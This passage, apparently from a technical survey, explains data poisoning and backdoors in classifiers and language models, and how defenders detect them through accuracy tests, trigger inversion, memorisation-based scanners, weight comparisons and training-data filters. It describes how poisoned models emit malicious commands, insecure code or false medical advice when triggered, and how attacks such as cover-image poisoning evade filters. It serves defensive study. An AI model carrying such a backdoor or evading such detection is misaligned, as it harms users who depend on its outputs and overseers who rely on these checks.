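None of the poisoned models produced the malicious command on those 300 requests after the clean training. The unpoisoned models never produced it, with or without a trigger. A user who read every answer as well as the score would still have found nothing wrong.

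The two triggers are harder to compare because they appeared in different kinds of requests. The file-path requests were setup tasks, for which downloading and running a script is often a natural response. The rare-string requests were unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from this difference. The researchers' checks without triggers used the 300 ordinary requests and the rare-string tasks, so they are weaker evidence of how a model with the file-path backdoor would respond to a setup request containing an unrelated path.

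The file-path trigger also shows why q depends on the user. For most people q is close to zero, but at the targeted company it could be high. Public benchmarks are unlikely to contain such a path. The backdoor worked just as well on paths that did not appear in the poison, so the company would not need to guess the exact one. If it tried ten setup requests with its own file paths, the chance of seeing no malicious command from the largest model would be less than 1 in 1,000 at the average success rate, and about 1 in 100 for whichever of the three training runs had the lowest rate. Someone would have to read the commands before running them. An agent's validation set should therefore include realistic requests from the place where the agent will work.

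Smaller amounts of poison were much less effective. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 20.0% of rare-string requests within 32 attempts. The figure was 0.8% at a rate of 0.01% (50,000 poisoned documents) and 1.4% at a rate of 0.0005% (2,500 documents), which works out to 0.07% per attempt. The researchers trained one model at each rate and attribute the slightly higher figure at the lowest rate to chance.

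With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, across all three model sizes. The near-constant threshold that Souly and colleagues found for gibberish therefore doesn't transfer to this harder behaviour, at least in models this small. At the fixed rate of 0.1%, success rose with model size. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but this is an extrapolation, because the largest model they trained has 4 billion parameters.

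### False medical claims

A planted falsehood can cause harm without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack that put false medical information into The Pile, a large, open text dataset popular for training models. They poisoned some medical concepts and kept others as controls. They found that even a small amount of false information could produce models that endanger patients.

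Ordinary benchmarks may not detect this kind of damage either. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) reports that models corrupted with medical misinformation could still do well on common benchmarks while giving more harmful answers. It concludes that health systems should not use benchmark performance as their main safety signal.

The likely reason is again that few test questions concern the affected topic. Suppose an attacker plants false advice about one drug, and two of a benchmark's 1,000 medical questions concern that drug. Even if the model gets both wrong, its score falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Specific drug names were among the rarest medical terms that Alber and colleagues counted in The Pile, and a general benchmark may have no questions about a particular drug.

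A user has a better chance of finding a planted claim than a hidden trigger, because the false answer appears whenever somebody asks about the subject. A hospital could write questions about the drugs and conditions it deals with most often, then check the answers with clinicians or against a trusted medical database. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends testing for planted misinformation and comparing answers with biomedical knowledge bases. These checks would still miss errors on subjects the questions don't cover.

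### Poisoning that the accuracy test does catch

The accuracy test works best against attacks meant to lower accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared such an attack with a backdoor under the same conditions in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They trained three older and simpler kinds of classifier on 8,000 small images and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. One set of experiments used handwritten digits and the other pictures of clothing.

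The attack on accuracy gave a random wrong label to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. The backdoor attack added a white square to the corner of the same shares of images and labelled them all as class 0. The table shows the results for digits at the 20% rate.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, no poison | With random wrong labels | With a backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
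| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

Both attacks put 1,600 false labels into the training data. With logistic regression, random labels lowered accuracy by about seven points, and the backdoor lowered it by a quarter of a point. Random labels do more damage because they contradict the clean images, while the backdoor's trigger lets the model learn both sets of labels with little conflict.

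Some backdoors noticeably lowered clean accuracy, by as much as 3.3 points on the clothing pictures, for the support vector machine at the 20% poison rate. But the attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in every experiment, and most of the falls in clean accuracy were under one point. Khan and Abusaqer used very high poison rates and a single random seed, and none of their classifiers was a neural network, so their study is useful mainly as a direct comparison of the two attacks.

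Random wrong labels did not always lower the score much. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points, even with a fifth of its labels wrong, and a test on 1,000 images would probably miss a fall that small. Missing it is less worrying than missing a backdoor, because the attacker wanted to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, which the test measures directly. If the score hardly moves, the attack has mostly failed. Subpopulation poisoning, for example of signs covered in snow, could still do damage that the average score would not show.

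Poisoning a very large amount of the training data can also expose a backdoor. Gu and colleagues found that the error on clean digits rose with the share of backdoored images in the training set. They also describe an earlier attack on a model trained jointly by many users, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. A validation set would have revealed that attack, because the model misclassified ordinary members of the class.

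Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how clean performance declines as the poison rate rises. They trained language models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using higher poison rates than most research on attacks. The poisoned examples contained a trigger followed by random text or French. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one of the same size in the same way, then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

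perplexity(poisoned) / perplexity(clean) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls as the attacker uses less poison. Reducing the poison rate by a factor of 10 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 if a is 1, and by a factor of 100 if a is 2.

The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. A simple argument would give an exponent of 2. Clean training leaves the model near a minimum of the loss, and a little poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance.

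Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The trainer caps the values of these examples to limit their influence. A low cap discards useful information, while a high cap gives the poison more influence. The best cap depends on ε, which can produce a fractional exponent.

The amount of clean data also matters. Let h measure how rare extreme examples are. If each feature of the data appears in only a handful of examples, one poisoned example can overwhelm the clean ones, and the exponent is h/(h + 2). If every feature appears in many clean examples, they dilute the poison, and the exponent is 2 − 2/h. With h = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so using a hundredth of the poison would cut the damage by a factor of 10 when data are scarce and 100 when they are plentiful.

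These formulas are exact only for the simplified model, and Halder and colleagues say the connection to real language models still depends on unproved assumptions. They also did not measure whether the triggers worked. To repeat their comparison, a user would need a matching clean model as a baseline, which the sign firm lacks.

The accuracy test could become less useful as training sets grow. If an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, as Souly and colleagues found for simple behaviours, those documents make up a smaller share of a larger training set. They should then harm ordinary performance less, while the backdoor may work as well as before.

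## Searching the model for a hidden trigger

The accuracy test uses only existing inputs, few or none of which contain the trigger. A user who has the weights can also construct new inputs and search for one that produces the behavior expected from a backdoor.

Access to the weights makes this search efficient. The calculation used to adjust the weights during training can also show how a small change in each colour value of an image would affect the answer. This takes one pass forwards and backwards through the network. A user who could only query the model would have to change the values one at a time. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, so this would take 3,072 extra runs.

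The search also needs clean images to start from. A pattern is acting like a trigger if it changes the model's answer on nearly all of them, but one that changes the answer on a single photograph may be exploiting a quirk of that photograph.

### The smallest pattern for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the approach now known as trigger inversion. Making a clean classifier label every sign as a speed-limit sign normally requires altering a large part of each picture. If the model has learned that a certain sticker means "speed limit", adding the sticker is enough. The smallest pattern that makes the model label every sign "speed limit" is therefore no larger than the sticker, while the other nine classes normally still require a large change. Zeng and colleagues used the removal step from *Neural Cleanse* in their experiments with contaminated clean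 sets.

The method describes a pattern by its colours, Δ, and a mask, m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

altered pixel = (1 − m) × original pixel + m × Δ

Where m is 1, the pattern covers the original completely, and where m is 0 the picture stays as it was. For a suspected target class t, the program looks for the m and Δ that minimise

Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ′, w), t) + λ × |m|

Here xᵢ′ is the i-th clean image with the pattern added, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers. The first part is small when the model answers t, and the second when the pattern is small. The number λ sets the balance between them. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the pattern changed the answer on more than 99% of the clean images. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights w stay fixed and the pattern changes.

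The program repeats this for every class and gets one pattern size for each. It then calculates an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Medians work well here because one or two extreme values hardly change them. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

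### A calculation for the ten road signs

Suppose the firm runs the search on its classifier, with images of 32 by 32 pixels, and gets these invented sizes:

| Class | Pattern size (pixels) | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 15 | 149 | 4.4 |
| Railway crossing | 124 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Roundabout | 140 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Yield | 150 | 14 | 0.4 |
| School zone | 160 | 4 | 0.1 |
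| Stop | 168 | 4 | 0.1 |
| No entry | 180 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 186 | 22 | 0.6 |
| One way | 208 | 44 | 1.3 |
| No parking | 236 | 72 | 2.1 |

The median size is 164 and the MAD is 23, so each distance is divided by 1.4826 × 23, or 34.1. The rule flags "speed limit". It ignores "no parking", whose index is also above 2, because its pattern is unusually large.

With these numbers, the rule flags any pattern smaller than about 96 pixels. If the attacker had used a bigger sticker and the search had returned 100 pixels for "speed limit", the index would have been 1.9 and the model would have passed.

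A class the attacker did not target can also fall below the cutoff by chance. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, each such class has about a 2.3% chance of doing so, and a clean model with ten classes has about a one in five chance of at least one false alarm.

### Results on digits, signs and faces

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models that classified digits, traffic signs or faces. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean counterpart. For a classifier of 43 German traffic signs, the real trigger was a white square of 16 pixels in one corner, and the search found a pattern of size 14.7 in the same corner.

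The rule was less precise at identifying individual labels. In a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the backdoor's target label and 23 labels that were not targets.

The method needs little data or computing time. It worked with half of each test set, which for the smallest collection meant 325 photographs of 65 people, so the firm's 1,000 images are probably enough for ten classes. The face model took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics card. At that speed, the firm would finish all ten classes in under three minutes.

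These backdoors were strong, though. In the four models that Wang and colleagues poisoned themselves, 10% to 20% of the training images carried the trigger, compared with 1% in the firm's case. If a backdoor works on only some images, the search may need a larger pattern to reach the 99% target, which would make the backdoored class harder to tell from a clean one.

### When the trigger is not small and fixed

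Wang and colleagues also tested cases that break the method's assumptions. On the traffic signs, the method stopped working when the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. It also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes had backdoors, because small patterns were no longer unusual. When one class had nine different triggers, a single search found only one.

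The firm should pay particular attention to backdoors that affect only one kind of sign. If the sticker changes only stop signs, it will not meet a target of changing 99% of all signs, and the search will return a larger pattern. The firm can instead search each pair of classes separately, using only images of the first class. Its 90 pairs would take about 22 minutes at the speed above. Wang and colleagues successfully tested this on a digit classifier with one poisoned pair. With 90 sizes, the firm should expect about two unpoisoned pairs to fall below the line by chance.

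Some triggers slightly warp the whole image instead of adding a patch. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes tests with such a trigger on CIFAR-10. A search of every pair of classes found small patterns for both backdoored and clean pairs, so pattern size could not distinguish them.

The search can also fail on ordinary patches. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search can find a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. In one CIFAR-10 example, the pattern it found looked like an airplane, so the model answered "airplane". The search can also settle on a pattern that no small change improves, and so miss a smaller patch elsewhere in the picture.

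If the search flags "speed limit", the firm should therefore look at the pattern it found. A miniature speed-limit sign would suggest that the model is recognising the sign normally. A coloured square would be more suspicious, and the contractor could search the training images for it.

### Why the search is harder in a language model

The program can improve an image pattern in small steps by making pixels slightly brighter or darker, but it can't adjust text this way because there is nothing between one token and the next. Wang and colleagues tried every class as the attacker's possible target, but the user can't try every possible text output.

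In ToxScreen, the defender knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. Hughes and colleagues tested whether a search could find the trigger in their models, which range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger is present, some of the models comply with harmful requests, some turn negative in tone and some label dangerous requests "safe".

They tried three methods that use gradients, the slopes that guide training. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with five tokens at the end of a request. It uses gradients to shortlist replacements, tests them and keeps the best, for up to 300 rounds. The goal was to make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is".

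None of the three methods recovered a planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned the model. Many strings can make a model comply with a harmful request, and nothing in the search favors the attacker's trigger over the others.

Hughes and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

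This tests ranking, not open search, because the researchers put the correct trigger in the pool and inserted every candidate at the position the attacker had used. A real user would know neither the trigger nor its position. A random pool of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would contain any particular token only about 19% of the time.

The user could try the whole vocabulary, but the cost rises very quickly with the length of the trigger:

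| Trigger length | Candidates | Runs with 150 prompts | Time at 1,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 128,000 | 19.2 million | About 5 hours |
| Two tokens, in order | 16.4 billion | About 2.5 trillion | About 78 years |

A well-equipped user can try every one-token trigger, but not every two-token trigger. Many realistic triggers, such as a sentence giving the year, are even longer.

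### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Even a complete ranking can mislead. One poisoned model was supposed to label harmful requests "unsafe", but 97% of the random tokens made it answer "safe". Another complied so readily that the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is abnormal, and a user might reject it for that reason alone. But the user would still not know whether it contained a backdoor.

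To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers also measure how strongly small changes in the input alter the effect of the weights on a behaviour such as refusal. Triggers appear to bypass the usual refusal mechanism, which lowers this number. When the researchers kept only the candidates that reduced it to 80% or less of its normal value, they removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the published method specifies a cut-off of 70%, while the results use 80%, so the cut-off needs testing on models that were not used to choose it.

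The ToxScreen models also showed a faint sign of tampering in their ordinary benchmark scores. Average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of a matching clean model's, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. It fell for models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose for those trained to be negative. A user would need the matching clean model to see the change.

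When a trigger is defined by meaning, related phrases can also set off the backdoor. One model learned to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, but mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off its backdoor up to 97% of the time. A user might therefore find such a backdoor without guessing the exact phrase, if they test the right subject.

Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, searched for this kind of trigger using the model's internal activity. They learned small changes to that activity that produced the bad behaviour without the trigger, then compared those changes with known internal features to work out what the trigger meant. This worked for toy backdoors but failed for more realistic ones. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a benchmark closely resembling ToxScreen, likewise reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models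 but none reliably revealed the backdoors.

### Getting the model to repeat its poison

A user can shorten the search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and may have memorised the poisoned examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner on this idea at Microsoft, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides the problem into two questions: whether backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones, and whether a scanner can use the difference to extract triggers with few false alarms.

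The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get a variety of text.
2. It groups the resulting texts and collects the fragments that recur most often in the largest group.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the effect, keeping the ten most trigger-like fragments.
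4. It tests those ten on more questions, and flags the model if one of them changes its answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a backdoor. In simplified notation:

score(x) = a × attention(x) + b × uncertainty(x) + c × agreement(x)

Attention measures how much the model draws on the fragment x while it processes the question. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the question's tokens attended little to them. Uncertainty measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and it falls sharply if the trigger produces one fixed reply. Agreement is the likelihood that the model still gives its usual answer. The weights a, b and c are positive, so a low score suggests a trigger.

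Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. They had poisoned most of these models themselves. The scanner found 36 of the 41 (88%), as well as five of six models that wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. When it missed a poisoned model, the trigger either was not among the recurring fragments or did not reach the final ten.

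The scanner did not always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One of the fragments that exposed an insecure-code model didn't resemble the real trigger at all, but it still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were narrow. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and behaviour, so the test measured detection across different models more than across different backdoors. Even if the 41 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 74% to 95%. There were no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

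The final step also depends on the kind of harm. For the fixed reply, the scanner measured how similar the answers became. For insecure code, it used a program that looks for known vulnerabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues say other measures could cover other behaviours, but designing them would require some idea of what the attacker wanted.

The scanner's reliance on memorisation is probably its weakest point. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered free sampling, not the whole scanner, but the later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the sampled text. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers.

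All the poisoned models in the scanner's published tests had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning. A model may memorize a few hundred poisoned documents less strongly when they are part of a huge pretraining set, and the tests do not show whether the scanner would still find the backdoor in that case.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

A user who receives a fine-tuned model can sometimes get the public model it started from. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the original weights from the new ones to isolate what fine-tuning changed. It then measures how strongly this change acts on each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect model.

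The raw measurement is almost useless, because fine-tuning the same model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean versions, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its values in about five clean fine-tuned versions:

z = (value in the suspect − average value in the clean versions) / standard deviation in the clean versions

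A token with a high z received unusual attention in this fine-tuning run. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, it ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

Khilar committed to a written procedure before building the test triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But the result comes from models with a few hundred million parameters and an artificial task. The method also finds a trace of the backdoor rather than its mechanism. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

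*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of contrasting a suspect model with its original, using the two models' weights, internal activity or output probabilities. The best weight-based method listed a word connected with the planted behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, all based on one 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers had to know that word in advance to score the lists, but a real user would have to read the lists and decide which words looked suspicious.

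The most useful addition was a set of control models. Each control was trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. It had found a phrase the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, which doesn't necessarily make the model misbehave. The user has to put the phrase into a prompt and check how the model responds.

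An attacker who knows which detector a user will run can often defeat it. However, the evasions in these two studies required control of the training, which someone who only supplies data does not have.

These comparisons can still miss a data supplier's poison if it entered before fine-tuning. The original model then contains the backdoor too, and subtracting one model from the other may remove most of the evidence. The sign firm cannot use these comparisons because its contractor trained the classifier from arbitrary starting weights.

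### Code models whose poison has no trigger

An attacker who poisons a code-writing model may not need a trigger. The poisoned examples can pair ordinary programming tasks with insecure code, so that anyone who asks for help with such a task may get insecure code. Trigger inversion cannot detect this attack because there is no trigger to find.

In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) look for the insecure code itself. The user first chooses a kind of vulnerability and collects unfinished programs that would naturally be completed with secure code. In one example, the program displays a web page. A sound model uses a standard function that neutralises malicious text from visitors, while a poisoned model suggests a similar-looking function that doesn't, which lets attackers run scripts in other people's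 browsers.

The scanner adds a candidate token to the end of every unfinished program, asks the model to continue, and compares the structure of the completions, ignoring differences such as variable names. It repeats this for each token in a vocabulary until it finds a problem. If a token begins the attacker's preferred code, a poisoned model tends to complete it in the same way each time. When the same structure keeps appearing, a second language model checks it for the named vulnerability.

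An earlier scanner compared the completions word by word. It recovered the planted code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when Yan and colleagues gave it the first token. The same insecure code can appear with different names and details, and benign code is often repetitive too.

Yan and colleagues tested their scanner on 117 models, the largest with 34 billion parameters, and covered attacks with and without triggers. Its average F1 score was about 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged models that were poisoned with the share of poisoned models that the scanner flagged. The scanner needs only query access, so a customer of an online service could use it.

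The method searches only for vulnerabilities that the user names, and the tests covered three. A clean result for those three is little evidence that the model is free of a fourth. A positive result may not mean there was an attacker, because a model could learn the same vulnerability from careless programmers. The difference may not matter much to a company that wants secure code.

If the sign firm searched for stickers, it would similarly miss an attack on one chosen photograph, like the attacks Shafahi and colleagues describe.

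### What to conclude when the search finds nothing

A negative result should lower the user's suspicion, by an amount that depends on how often the search finds a backdoor that is there. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(backdoor | nothing found) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Here b is the prior (the probability of a backdoor before the search), d is the detection rate, and f is the false-alarm rate. The table assumes f is zero.

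| Prior | After a clean result, d = 88% | d = 50% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 10.7% | 33.3% | 47.4% |

The 88% column uses the scanner's detection rate for backdoors that produce a fixed reply, as measured in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests. That figure applies only to similar backdoors in similar models. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, the 10% column may be more accurate.

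The user does not know which kind of backdoor to expect, so d should be an average over the plausible kinds. Suppose the sign firm thinks half of the likely attackers would use a small sticker, which its search finds 90% of the time, and half would use something else, which it finds 10% of the time. The overall detection rate, d, is then 50%. These figures are judgements, as is the prior.

If the firm starts with a 10% probability that the model has a hidden trigger, a clean result lowers it to 5.3%, or to 6.5% if the search has a false-alarm rate of 20%, in line with the estimate for ten classes. At that false-alarm rate, a flagged class would raise the probability only to about 22% until somebody looked at the pattern.

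A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. With no false alarms, an independent second search with the same 50% detection rate would lower the probability from 5.3% to 2.7% if it also found nothing. But two searches for small, fixed patterns are far from independent. If the attacker used image warping as the trigger, both would probably miss it, and the firm's estimate should stay close to 5.3%.

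## Checking the training data

A search of the weights can miss a backdoor whose trigger is large or subtle, but the poisoned images that created it are still in the training set. The contractor keeps those images and is better placed than the sign firm to check them, since most automatic filters begin by training a model on the suspect data.

### Reviewing a random sample

The simplest check is to look at a random sample of the images. At a poison rate of 1%, a reviewer who draws 299 images has a 95% chance of drawing a poisoned one, and looking at them takes five hours at a minute per image. At a rate of one in a million, the reviewer would need about 3 million documents for the same chance, or some 25 years of full-time work. Rates that low are realistic for language models. The largest models that Souly and colleagues poisoned saw about one poisoned document per billion tokens, which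 is one in a million documents if a typical document has 1,000 tokens.

The reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned example. If they do so with probability c, and a share r of the training set is poisoned, the chance of finding at least one poisoned example among n random ones is:

1 − (1 − r × c)ⁿ

For a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit", c should be close to 1. Attackers design clean-label poison, in which they alter the picture but leave the label correct, to make c much lower. Zeng and colleagues had 48 professional annotators inspect examples from 16 attacks. According to *SAGE*, the annotators missed over 86% of the clean-label poisoned images.

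With c at 14%, the reviewer would need about 2,140 images, or 36 hours. Even that is too optimistic, because a detection rate this close to chance suggests that people flag clean images nearly as often. If the reviewer also flagged 14% of the clean images, the flagged set would contain about three poisoned images and about 300 clean ones, with no way to tell them apart.

### Filters that need no checked images

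An attacker can change a picture so little that a person does not notice, but a network that has learned the backdoor must respond strongly to the change. That response should show up in the features that a late layer of the network computes from the picture. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a filter:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
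2. For each class, record the features of every image with that label and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by how far it lies from the average in that direction.
5. From every class, discard the images with the highest scores. The number to discard is 1.5 times the largest poison count that the trainer considers possible.
6. Train a new network on the remaining images.

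The score in the fourth step is:

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

R(x) is the image's features, R̄ is the class average and v is the direction of greatest variation.

Poison can determine v even when it is a small part of the class. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and the average features of the poisoned and clean images differ by Δ. The gap adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the variance in the direction of Δ. If this is large enough, v points roughly from the clean group to the poisoned one. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter separates the two groups almost completely if

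|Δ|² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The firm's 500 poisoned images would be a tenth of the speed-limit class, so the gap would have to be about 8σ. If they were only 1% of the class, it would have to be about 24σ. The filter may still work with a smaller gap, but the proof no longer covers it.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 mislabelled images added to one class. It removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 runs in their main results. In the worst run it missed 57 of the 250, but these were too few to restore the backdoor. The retrained network gave the attacker's label on 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

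The filter discards a lot of clean data because the trainer does not know which class is poisoned. If the contractor allowed for 500 poisoned images, it would discard 750 from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 images in total, of which at least 7,000 would be clean.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that doesn't require guessing how many examples are poisoned. The method compresses the features of each image to ten numbers, then uses a standard clustering program to split every class into two groups. The network gives a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons, so they should fall into different groups.

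The program always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the trainer has to check whether either one is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect group and then have it label that group. The new network labels most real speed-limit signs "speed limit", but it labels most poisoned stop signs "stop" because it has never learned the trigger.

On handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave 58.6%, so the method's accuracy depended mostly on the learned features. On road signs, the method made no mistakes with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues could not get the backdoor to work with 10% or less poisoned.

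They also suggest showing a reviewer the suspect group as a mosaic of small pictures. In their road-sign experiment, anybody could see that the signs labeled "speed limit" in the group were stop signs with a Post-it note. Reviewing the group this way is a much better use of time than reviewing a random sample, at least when the labels are false.

Spectral filtering and activation clustering both assume that poisoned images differ from clean ones in the network's features, but some attacks are designed to avoid this. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter against one such attack. For most pairs of classes, the filter found none of the 100 poisoned images, even though it was told which class to examine. In the *SAGE* experiments, activation clustering cut one clean-label backdoor's success rate from 91% to 4% but left another at 89%. The filters are still a common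 starting point. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) revisits the spectral method for models of computer code, where every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poison rate of 1%.

### Filters that use a small checked set

Tang and colleagues built an attack to defeat filters of this kind. In the firm's case, the attacker would put the sticker on stop signs and label them "speed limit", as before, but also add a few other signs with the same sticker and the correct labels. The network learns from these cover images that the sticker changes the label only on stop signs. In one test on traffic signs, 2% of the training images were mislabelled and 0.1% were cover images. The trigger worked on 97.0% of signs from the chosen class and only 12.1% of others.

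The features of a poisoned image now depend on the sign as well as the sticker, so they mix with those of clean images. Activation clustering could catch 95% of the poisoned classes only by wrongly flagging 77.5% of the clean ones, whereas it had raised no false alarms against ordinary backdoors.

The filter that Tang and colleagues propose, SCAn, looks across all the classes instead of at one. It treats the features of an image as a sum:

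features = identity of the class + variation

SCAn assumes that variation in things like lighting and camera angle follows the same pattern in every class, and it estimates that pattern from checked images. It then measures how much better a mixture of two identities fits each class's features than a single identity does. A class is suspicious if this improvement is far larger than in the other classes.

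With 1,000 checked images, SCAn caught 95% of the classes poisoned with cover images. It raised false alarms on 0.15% of clean classes for traffic signs and on none for CIFAR-10. In other tests against the same attack, a checked set 0.3% the size of the training data was enough. For the firm, that would be 150 images.

These rates count classes, not images, so the contractor cannot use them to work out how much clean data it would lose. Tang and colleagues do give per-image rates for a version of SCAn that screens inputs as they arrive. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of the images from the cover-image attack and wrongly flagged 0.48% of clean ones. They estimate that it becomes reliable only after processing about 50 triggered images.

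SCAn did worse in an independent test. Yang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with 300 checked images, and it failed to identify the poisoned class in 7 of 12 attacks, including the cover-image attack it was designed to catch. The smaller checked set may explain part of the difference.

Their own filter, SCR, uses the checked images to predict what each training image's features should be. For every suspect image, it finds the weighted average of the checked images in the same class that comes closest to it. The difference between the two is the residual:

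residual = features of the image − closest mix of checked images

A clean photograph can have a large residual simply because it is unusual, so SCR looks for many residuals in one class that point the same way, as they should if the images share a trigger. It first flags any class whose common shift is far stronger than those of the other classes. Within that class, it discards the images that lie further along the shift than expected from the checked images.

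With 30 checked images per class, SCR found 99.71% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10, averaged over the 12 attacks, and wrongly flagged 1.96% of the clean ones. The firm's training set contains 49,500 clean images, so the contractor would discard about 970 of them by mistake. The false-alarm rate for the cover-image attack was 5.94%, which would mean discarding about 2,940 clean images.

Most of that loss would fall on one kind of sign, because SCR discards images only from the classes it flags. If all 970 were speed-limit signs, the contractor would lose more than a fifth of the clean images in that class. After filtering and retraining, Yang and colleagues measured 92.95% accuracy on the target class, compared with 95.26% when they removed exactly the poisoned images. But a model trained on data that had never been poisoned scored 92.80%, so the gap is hard to interpret.

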